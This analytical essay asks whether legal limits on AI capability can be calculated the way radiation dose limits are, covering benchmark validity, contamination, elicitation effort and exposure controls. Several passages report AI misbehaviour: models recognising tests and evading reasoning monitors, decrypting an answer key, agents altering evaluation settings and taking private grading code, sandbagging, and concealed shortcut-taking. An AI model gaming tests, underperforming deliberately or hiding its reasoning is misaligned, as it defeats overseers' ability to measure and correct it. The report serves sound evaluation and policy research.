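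The laboratory records suggest several reasons for the gap. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Many participants also made little use of the models' capabilities, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph.

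Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a beginner gets from a model today, but someone who learns to use the model well could still draw on the rest of its ability.

Forecasters expected too much from AI in the biology laboratory and too little in hacking. Adding a standard safety margin could correct the hacking estimate but would make the biology estimate worse.

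Even a precise trial result would need to be converted into expected harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' view that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied success by five, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Harm would therefore rise much less than ability, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. In radiation protection, by contrast, five times the dose means five times the added risk.

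After the forecasters learned the trial results, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial alone may not explain the convergence.

### Why trial results go out of date

The laboratory trial finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released while the participants were still working. In METR's tests, the length of software task that AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months, a rate that would triple it in the six months between the last session and the paper. AI's ability to help with laboratory work may improve at a different rate, but today's models are several generations newer than those in the trial.

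A trial result can go out of date even if no new model appears, because it also depends on the users and their tools. People get better at asking for help, and companies make their products easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can now carry out some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier models could only explain the steps. A beginner with such an agent gets a different kind of help than a trial participant who typed questions into a chat window in 2025.

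Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. The result is better evidence about the gap between benchmarks and practice in mid-2025. A regulator could assume the same gap applies to later models, but only another trial would show whether it does.

A developer can run a benchmark on a new model within days, and experts can estimate what a score would mean before any model has reached it. A regulator could use benchmarks for quick decisions and correct the conversion from score to expected harm with occasional trials, much as a monitoring service corrects its badge readings with a calibration factor. However, the relationship between a model's score and its effect on users may change between trials, whereas a badge's response to radiation stays roughly the same between calibrations.

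### Why catastrophes provide no dose-response curve

A dose-response curve shows how harm changes with the size of an exposure. Records of the atomic bomb survivors provided the data for one for radiation. No comparable record can exist for catastrophes caused with the help of AI, because society would act to prevent a second catastrophe long before there were enough cases to draw a curve.

Popular AI models also reach users all over the world at about the same time. Epidemiologists can compare people who received high and low doses, but researchers studying a model's harm have no comparable population that the model didn't affect. If attacks increase after a release, the cause might be the model, a war or a rise in the price of cryptocurrency.

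Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can have been, but this upper bound is weak. If an event has not happened in n years and its yearly rate is constant, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Twenty years without an attack would give an upper bound of 0.15 attacks a year, or about one every seven years. But the years before capable AI existed provide no evidence about its effect. Two years with capable AI and no attacks would give an upper bound of 1.5 attacks a year, which is far too high to be reassuring.

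Cybersecurity offers the nearest thing to a natural experiment. In April 2017, a group published attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry happened to contain an off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had meant to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that such attacks, with modest changes, could have caused around $100 billion in damage. The same tools could therefore have led to anywhere from about $1 billion to $100 billion in damage, so even a perfect measurement of ability would leave a wide range of possible harm.

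The relationship between evaluation scores and harm also changes over time as people learn to defend themselves, unlike the cancer risk from a gray of gamma rays. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers, until better security made this much harder.

The ICRP extrapolates from high doses to low ones, but an AI regulator would have to extrapolate upwards, from ordinary crime to disasters that have not happened.

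### What incident records can add

For ordinary cybercrime, records of real attacks could reveal a large error in a risk model. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses do not visibly increase, somebody should review the model. Smaller errors would be hard to notice because ransom payments and other losses vary greatly from year to year.

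Records of successful attacks also give only the product of two quantities in the damage equation, the number of attempts and the success rate. If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10% while the police halved the number of attempts from 1,000 to 500, there would still be 50 successful attacks. Separating the two quantities requires data on failed attacks, but criminals rarely describe their failures, and companies may not report attacks or even notice them.

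AI developers can see part of what is missing. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their users had sought help with all 14 attacker objectives in a standard catalogue, from gathering information about a target to doing the final damage. These findings can help researchers check whether a scenario includes the right steps. SaferAI's risk models use the same catalogue, so researchers could compare them directly with Anthropic's findings.

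The accounts are not a representative sample, however. Anthropic chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because it knew enough about what their users had done. Criminals who escaped detection, or who used another company's model, do not appear. If Anthropic became better at detecting misuse, it would ban more accounts even if misuse stayed the same. The records also can't show which attacks would have succeeded without AI, and converting a score into expected harm requires knowing that.

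A year with little damage would be equally hard to interpret. SaferAI's estimates assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities and that defences stay the same. Low losses might mean that the experts had overestimated the model, that its safeguards had stopped criminals from using it, or that companies had improved their security. Telling these explanations apart would require data on requests that safeguards blocked and attacks that defenders stopped, and much of that data is not public.

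## When do evaluation scores misstate what a model can do?

Estimates of harm based on evaluation scores inherit the errors in those scores. A score that is too low could put a dangerous model under a limit, and one that is too high could put a harmless model over it. A calibration laboratory can check a dosimeter in a beam of known strength, but AI testers have no model of known ability to check a test against. The nearest equivalent is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault, for example by training it on the test answers.

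### Tests that measure something else

Construct validity is how well a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. A biology test has low construct validity if models fail it because its English is convoluted.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most (78%) came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% came with evidence of construct validity, and 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many reused exam questions, which can be misleading. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show how well a model would do with harder ones.

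If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with one another, so they may not measure separate abilities. Tests of bias, or of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all. A shared format, such as multiple choice or marking by an AI judge, predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

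Faulty questions and answer keys are a simpler problem, and their effect is easier to measure. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions in their own subfields. Some questions left out a necessary assumption or had a wrong answer in the key. In other cases the automatic grader was at fault. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on three expert-written benchmarks.

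| Benchmark | Questions before and after review | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics, from the broad test Humanity's Last Exam | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of solids and liquids | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt, on research-level physics | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The HLE-Physics result is the least convincing. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in earlier runs and deleted the faulty ones, so any faulty questions it had passed stayed in the test. Deleting 86 questions on which a model scored nothing would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82% even if its answers stayed the same. CMT-Benchmark is a fairer comparison because the physicists kept all but one of its questions, repaired 29 and used the same grader before and after. On CritPt, most of the increase came from changes in the grading. The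 model already scored 82.6% on the 56 questions the physicists reviewed before they repaired any of them.

Errors of this size would matter for a capability limit. CritPt v2 counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, so a 55-point error on it would move the index by 5.5 points. The effect on Humanity's Last Exam as a whole is smaller; *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting the exam raised the accuracy of eight models by an average of 7 to 10 points.

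Faults are common in other fields too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 26% of them, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment. These figures are rough. On one coding benchmark, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had independently fixed. Of the agent's findings, 58% matched the maintainers' list, and some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

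Some benchmark faults raise scores. SWE-Bench Pro is a programming benchmark with 731 public tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some tests reject correct code, while others accept incomplete code. The best model had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones.

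Expert review finds these faults, but it is expensive. OpenAI had five engineers examine each suspect task. Statistical screening can reduce the work by picking out questions with odd results, such as those that strong models fail more often than weak ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found that up to 84% of the questions they flagged this way were faulty. Automatic repair has worked less well. In an experiment described in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), AI models rewrote faulty questions and removed many flaws, but introduced new ones in 56% to 68% of the revised questions.

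### Models that have seen the answers

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Contamination raises scores without a matching gain in ability. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model on ordinary examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained only on ordinary examples.

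Contamination also affects commercial models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined an earlier programming benchmark whose 500 tasks come from public software projects. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact problem details for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Counting those as failures would lower its score by 6.2 points.

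The same benchmark also had faults that made scores too low. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59%). Faults in the benchmark therefore pushed the best score at the time, 80.9%, both up and down, and nobody knows which effect was larger. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after the second audit.

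Contamination matters less when people only want to know which model is better. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997) because contamination had raised most models' scores by similar amounts. Among the exceptions was a model whose advantage on the original questions of a mathematics benchmark, compared with the reworded ones, was about 16 points larger than a clean model's. Stable rankings help someone choosing between models, but a legal limit would apply to the score itself.

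Rewording the questions also misses much of the effect. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, deliberately leaked 100 questions to four models during training. The models gained 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on reworded versions they had never seen, so an auditor who compared the two would have found an advantage of only 6 points. Xiao and Cheng's conclusion about rankings mostly holds despite this objection, because the order also changed little on newly written questions. However, the models they tested date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period and are much older than today's frontier models.

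An AI agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this on medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). The agent could find answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older benchmark. Leaked material inflated scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Cutting off the internet would prevent this, but would also remove a tool that a real user would have. A compromise is to block known copies of the test and log every page the agent visits.

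Testers can avoid most contamination by keeping the questions private, and they can use a private set to check a public one. *GIM* (2026) presents a benchmark with public and private halves and reports that the two gave almost the same ability estimates for 47 model configurations, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the public half had not yet been compromised. But a private test is harder for outsiders to check for faults. The physicists who reviewed CritPt could not see its official solutions and had to work out their own.

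### Too little effort to bring out a model's ability

Evaluation scores are too low when testers do too little capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much one form of elicitation, extra computation, matters. At the UK AI Security Institute, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual for each task. They also let the models submit up to 999 answers per task and counted the task as solved if any answer was correct.

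| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the programming benchmarks were small partly because those benchmarks already had generous limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large amounts of computation, so a test with a fixed low limit may understate their abilities more than those of older models.

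In half the runs, the models received feedback after each attempt on whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain from the larger limit was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The more relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again, while an amateur following bad laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks.

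Tools can make a similar difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite results for Grok 4, whose score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 25.4% to 38.6% with web access, though leaked answers may explain part of the gain. Prompts matter too. On four of their benchmarks, Desai and colleagues got model rankings that correlated at only 0.25 with an earlier study's, probably because the earlier testers had included worked examples in the prompt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that, on some agent tasks, METR found much larger differences between elicitation methods than between versions of a model.

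A score is a lower bound on ability, provided that the test is sound and the model has not seen the answers. A model that fails a problem might have solved it with more time, better tools or a different prompt. Testers can therefore use a score to show that a model exceeds a capability limit, but not to prove that it complies.

Testers can at least state how much effort they made. *Frontier Lag* argues that without that information, a claim about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against computation instead of a single score. If the curve flattens, more computation of the same kind would probably add little. On a medical benchmark, all six models' curves flattened within the usual limit. On a set of hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the testers had not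 found the limit of the models' ability.

Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into testing a model. One developer's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, ties that effort to the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about. If pushing a model past a limit took a well-funded government's resources, the model would count as exceeding that limit only if governments were among those attackers. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% on this criterion, but wanted it to specify the attackers' resources and how much computation the developer would use for further training.

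### Models that respond to being tested

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Whether knowing about a test makes a score too high, too low or neither depends on what the model does with the knowledge.

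Sometimes a model recognises a test and uses that knowledge to get a higher score. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted the answers. Anthropic later improved its method for detecting such solutions and found a few more. Correcting for them lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several agents worked together, the new method flagged 11 answers, but after Anthropic blocked the leaks, the model still answered eight of those questions correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went further, changing evaluation settings and retrieving private grading code.

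Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes a model's score too low, so it is more dangerous when testers want to rule out a capability. Researchers have studied it by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the hidden ability in advance, they can check whether a test finds it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper that reviews these experiments, reports that further training on a few good examples often recovers the ability. Adding random noise to the model can also help detect sandbagging. If the score rises, the model was probably underperforming, since noise should not improve a model that is already performing as well as it can.

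Both methods work by changing the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that some concealment cannot be found by testing an unchanged model, however many questions the testers ask. Outside testers would therefore need enough access to modify the model, which developers may be reluctant to give. Researchers tested the methods on models they had deliberately given a hidden ability, so it is also uncertain how well the methods would work on a model that had learned to underperform without anyone intending it.

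### Indicators that become targets

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Training an AI model can have the same effect. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

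A monitor that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement, though much of the change was that the model had become less likely to mention the shortcuts it took. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Keeping the indicator out of training protects it, but developers cannot do the same with every test result because they use some results to decide what to improve.

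Optimizing a model for one test can have side effects that a second test reveals. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on tests of whether they answer harmless ones. A developer that looked only at the refusal scores might mistake an overcautious model for a safer one.

Developers now compete for high scores, but under a legal limit on capability, a developer whose model was close to the limit would want a low score. It could get one by making less effort to elicit the model's capabilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, testing at the usual limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 5 million would lower the average score by about 12 points without making the model any less capable. A regulator would therefore have to specify the amount of elicitation and would have good reason not to leave the test to the developer.

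### Independent testers and several tests

Independent testers have less reason to want a particular result, but they need access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

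The case for independent testing draws largely on other industries, such as financial auditing and product safety. Direct evidence from AI is more limited, but the physics review supports part of the case, since outside experts found faults that had made a leading model look much weaker than it was. However, independence does not solve weak elicitation, because an outside tester with a small budget may get a lower score than the developer would.

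Using several tests helps if they have different weaknesses. Costa examined 71 published measurements used to track AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. These share tasks and methods, so a mistake in either could affect all of them. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that tests from different organisations can also share errors if they use the same format. A regulator who wanted to check a multiple-choice biology test would learn more from a laboratory trial than from a second multiple-choice test.

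## Should limits on AI capability be calculated as dose limits are?

The case for a calculated limit on AI capability copies the reasoning behind dose limits. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can directly measure the thing that needs limiting.
2. Something measurable rises and falls with it.
3. Observed harm shows how to convert the measurement.
4. A trusted body can fix the conversion by convention and revise it as evidence improves.
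5. Therefore the law should set the limit on the calculated quantity.

Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out such a calculation for AI, and their results bear on every step.

### Testing the premises

*Radiation protection at CERN* (2013), a guide from the particle physics laboratory, grants that legal limits in directly measurable quantities would be desirable if they could express the biological effects of radiation. Direct measurement is also out of reach for biological weapons, because nobody can responsibly run the real test. It is more feasible for hacking, where testers can let a model attack a realistic network and count its successes. Anterola and colleagues estimated in two ways how often Claude Mythos Preview would complete a full attack. It had finished a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, or 60%. Multiplying the estimated chances of success for each phase gave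 8.4%, though those estimates came from a ransomware scenario, which may explain part of the gap. Their harm estimate used the 60% figure, which was closer to a measurement. Somebody still has to calculate the harm, because success on a test network is not damage in the world, but testers can largely measure the hacking capability itself.

The second premise is that test scores track capability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that benchmarks mainly indicate whether a capability exists and provide little information about how likely people are to use it or how much damage would follow. Dosimeters are inexact too, but they mostly err on the safe side by overstating the dose, whereas a test score is more likely to understate a model's ability.

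The third premise is the weakest. Cybercrime at least leaves a record of losses. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found that nobody has observed any of the three quantities their formula needs: the number of sophisticated attacks, their rate of success and the harm each one does. Radiation protection also started with poor evidence and still relies on animal experiments, but its evidence improved as doctors followed exposed people for longer. Some of the evidence on AI may get worse. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers are building AI into their work in ways outsiders cannot see. Researchers will find it harder to identify attacks made without AI, which they need as a baseline, and may have to rely on trials with volunteers.

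A convention can be useful even when it is inexact, which supports the fourth premise. Harrison and colleagues distinguish using science to build a workable system of protection from using it to estimate one person's risk as accurately as possible. AI companies lack even a shared convention. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did three times as well, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy required no action in response. A common rule would have treated the two models alike. The objection is that a convention with little evidence behind it gives great power to whoever writes it. Whoever writes an AI convention would have much more room for choice than the ICRP had when it set its factor for alpha particles.

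Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the regulator also had unlike things to add together. Effective dose lets an employer add gamma rays from outside the body to plutonium dust in the lungs. When hospitals compare doses from the same procedure, Harrison and colleagues prefer measurable quantities, because nothing needs converting. A regulator worried about one threat, with one good test for it, likewise has nothing to convert. The regulator needs a calculated quantity when it has to weigh the risk of hacking against biological risk, or one way of releasing a model against another.

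### Capability belongs to the source

A dose is what a person receives, but capability is a property of the model, so its closest counterpart in radiation protection is activity, the number of decays per second in a radioactive source. Suppose a source gives 1 mSv an hour to someone standing a metre away. Moving to 10 metres cuts the dose rate by a factor of 100, and a shield that stops 99% of the radiation cuts it by another factor of 100. Together they make the dose rate 10,000 times lower without changing the source's activity.

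Jackson and colleagues make the same distinction when they call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". For AI, the equivalents of distance and shielding are rules about who may use the model, filters on what it will answer, and monitoring. Anterola and colleagues include them through an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface. They build each factor from five parts:

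exposure = access × capability retained × speed of use × chance of escaping detection + leakage

"Leakage" covers routes around the controls. If only vetted customers may use a model, the factor is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The table gives the resulting estimates for a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview.

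| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Extra damage from cyberattacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a downloadable copy | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Restricting the model to vetted customers cuts the estimated damage by more than 99%. The model's ability matters much less in this calculation, because 73% of the $67.9 billion estimated for public access comes from phishing, business email fraud and other common crimes that need little skill. If the model completed the simulated attack 20% of the time instead of 60%, the estimate would fall only to $55.9 billion, and if it never succeeded, to $49.9 billion. A limit of $1 billion a year would therefore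 forbid public access even to a model that failed the test every time.

These figures cannot support a legal limit. The exposure factors are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say, and the estimates scale with a figure for worldwide cybercrime whose 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimates also leave out AI's help to defenders. But the figures aren't needed to see that two companies with equally capable models can create very different risks, and that a limit on capability alone would treat them the same.

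Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, therefore propose one limit on how capable any system may become and another on who may use systems below that limit. Radiation law similarly has separate rules for sources and for doses.

A limit on the source is still needed where controls on exposure can fail. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A test of the original model is a poor guide to how the altered copies will behave. Theft of the weights would have the same effect. If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, the model should therefore have to meet a limit with its safeguards removed.

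Exposure also includes what a model itself can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that restricting a system's tools and permissions would make loss of control less likely and less severe. Such restrictions failed in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Reactions to the measurement

A neutron deposits the same energy whether or not anyone is measuring it. People do react to being measured, though. A worker who fears losing a job can leave the dosimeter badge in a locker, and inspectors have to watch for that.

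With AI, the developer can put too little effort into a test and the model can recognise that it is being tested. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies may try to get a system classified in a less regulated category. A fixed formula makes this easier in one respect, because a developer can work out which score to lower and by how much. If a regulator averaged five tests equally and a model was 2 points over the limit, the developer could bring it down to the limit by lowering any one score by 10 points.

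Secret tests, outside testers and a required level of effort would make it harder to conceal a model's ability. These measures work better against concealment by the developer than by the model, since a model that hides its ability can also fool an outside tester. A calculated limit offers no special protection because it combines scores after the tests are over, when any concealment has already affected them.

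### Tests that expire within months

A gray measured in 1990 is the same quantity as a gray measured today, but AI tests stay useful for a much shorter time. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues chose the 32-step attack as their main indicator partly because no model was close to solving it every time. By December, two models had solved a much harder network in every completed run, so the 32-step attack would probably no longer distinguish between the best models.

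One way around an unstable scale is to limit the rate of change. Anterola and colleagues propose this for AI that speeds up AI research, where they could not model any particular path to harm. Their limit is progress at least five times faster than a fixed past trend, over at least three months. They measure progress in points on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For Claude Mythos Preview the calculation was:

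1. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161. That is 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.
2. Earlier Claude models had improved by 16.4 points a year.
3. The ratio is 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66, which is below 5.

This is already a calculated limit, and anyone with the scores and dates can check it. Another advantage is that changing the unit of the index would not change the ratio. But the calculation does not convert progress to harm, so it cannot show that five is the right number. Anterola and colleagues derived five from the companies' existing thresholds. Three months at five times the normal speed gives 12 extra months of progress, the same as a year at double speed, which is Anthropic's threshold. However, the two rules agree only for those periods. A company that progressed at 2.66 times the trend for a whole year would gain about 20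 extra months and never reach the limit of five.

The calculation also gives the same result whether the faster progress came from AI or from the company buying more computers. It is retrospective, because a model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help.

### Harms with a threshold and harms without one

Publication 147 proposes using absorbed dose, which can be measured, for limits meant to prevent injuries that occur only above a threshold. Where an AI harm also has a threshold, a limit on a test result may work better than a limit on calculated harm.

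Phishing and fraud resemble the stochastic effects of radiation. A slightly better model makes a few more messages convincing, and each additional user might use it to commit a crime. No level of ability is clearly safe, so a limit could only mark how much extra crime society will tolerate. Reducing exposure through filters and account checks makes more sense than banning models that reach a certain score, much as employers reduce radiation doses even when they are already below the limit.

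Breaking into a well-defended network without human help is more like a tissue reaction, because an attacker who completes 20 of 32 steps may do no damage. No model completed the whole simulated attack before 2026, so Anterola and colleagues set their lowest trigger at the first full completion. They state that the trigger would stand even if their dollar figures were wrong. Their work is the most detailed attempt so far to calculate a limit from expected harm, but the limit it arrives at is a test result.

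The rule Anterola and colleagues propose needs repair because one lucky attempt can trigger it, which they meant to prevent. It applies only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough. The rule is also likely to miss some models that can succeed. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time and so not trigger it. The threshold also depends on the amount of computation, since models complete more attacks when they have more. Anterola and colleagues set the amount at 100 million tokens, but an attacker could pay for more.

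Biological weapons are harder to classify. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, some of which mainly need information while others need materials and practical skill. If one stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attempt has at most a 1% chance, however good the advice on the other stages. That looks like a threshold, where AI does little harm until it helps with the hardest stage. But some stages have alternative routes. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works. Would-be attackers also differ in skill, so help that lets one succeed is useless or unnecessary for another. Across many attackers, the risk would rise gradually even if each had a sharp threshold.

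AI that speeds up AI research would have a threshold if progress became self-sustaining above some level of ability, but nobody knows whether or where that would happen.

### Five kinds of limit compared

A calculated limit is easy to confuse with a risk threshold because both refer to harm. With a risk threshold, an assessor makes the best estimate of a particular model's risk, using any sound method. A calculated limit requires everyone to use the same tests and conversion, and the law treats the result as exact even though the true risk is uncertain. The table compares these two with three alternatives.

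| Limit on | Accuracy | Predictability | Ease of gaming | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, because small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless | High, because developers can estimate it before training | Moderate, through more efficient training | Low if it triggers only reports and tests |
| One test score | Good if the test closely resembles the threat, otherwise poor | Clear rule, but the result comes after training | Easy unless outsiders run the test | Moderate, because one bad test affects one threat |
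| Calculated harm, with a fixed conversion | Poor at present | Clear rule until the next revision | Hard through one test, easier through lobbying over weights | High, because one wrong weight affects every model |
| Estimated risk | Best in principle, but estimates vary widely | Low, because assessors disagree | Easy for whoever makes the estimate | High if a ban depends on it |
| A case-by-case safety argument | Potentially good, because it can use all the evidence | Low, because it depends on the reviewer | Easy if the developer selects the evidence | Mostly confined to one model |

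*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes these differences in timing. A developer learns test results only after development and a model's effect on society only after release. A company could therefore spend a large sum on a model before finding that it exceeds a calculated limit. The report also compares how easily outsiders can check each quantity. They can repeat a test, but checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. The report recommends choosing the kind of threshold that fits the purpose of the rule and, in line with earlier research, concludes that no single metric is enough.

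*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, favours capability thresholds as "an effective compromise". It would use compute only as a first filter and considers risk thresholds too hard to apply for now. That position suits the companies because they mostly write and judge their own capability thresholds. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made a similar recommendation from outside the industry. They proposed using risk estimates to decide where to set capability thresholds.

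A safety case replaces fixed numerical limits with a case-by-case argument. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular environment. The paper would require a safety case before a project passed each of a series of checkpoints, and the project would stop if nobody could make one. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which a limit on a test score does not do unless the rule says so. But the paper also says that full safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible, so its proposal, applied strictly, would stop work on those models altogether. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that a safety case has to follow a system's capabilities throughout its life, because an argument made at release may not stay true.

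Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases and risk models as complementary because a developer can use estimates from a risk model as evidence in a safety case. Calculated harm can be used as evidence in the same way. At present it is more useful for deciding where to set a limit and which form of access to allow than as the limit itself. For hacking, a limit on results from realistic simulated attacks would be more accurate and easier to check than a limit on calculated harm. For biology, which has no such test, a safety argument reviewed by outsiders is better than a formula whose inputs nobody has observed.

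### What a calculated limit would have to specify

Radiation laws can refer to effective dose without spelling it out because the ICRP has already defined every part of it. A law on AI would have to settle at least eight points to define its limit. The table illustrates these points using a limit on success in attacking company networks, which needs less conversion than a limit on annual damage.

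| Point to settle | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Tests | Six simulated networks that only the official testers have seen |
| Elicitation effort | 100 million tokens per attempt, standard hacking tools, safeguards off |
| Weights | The model's highest success rate on any network counts |
| Reference user | A person with moderate hacking skills, and separately the model alone |
| Safety margin | A limit of 5%, although experts think serious danger begins at 20% |
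| Uncertainty | The developer must show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit |
| Expiry | After one year, or sooner if several models solve most of the networks |
| Consequence | Only vetted customers may use the model until an outside audit approves wider access |

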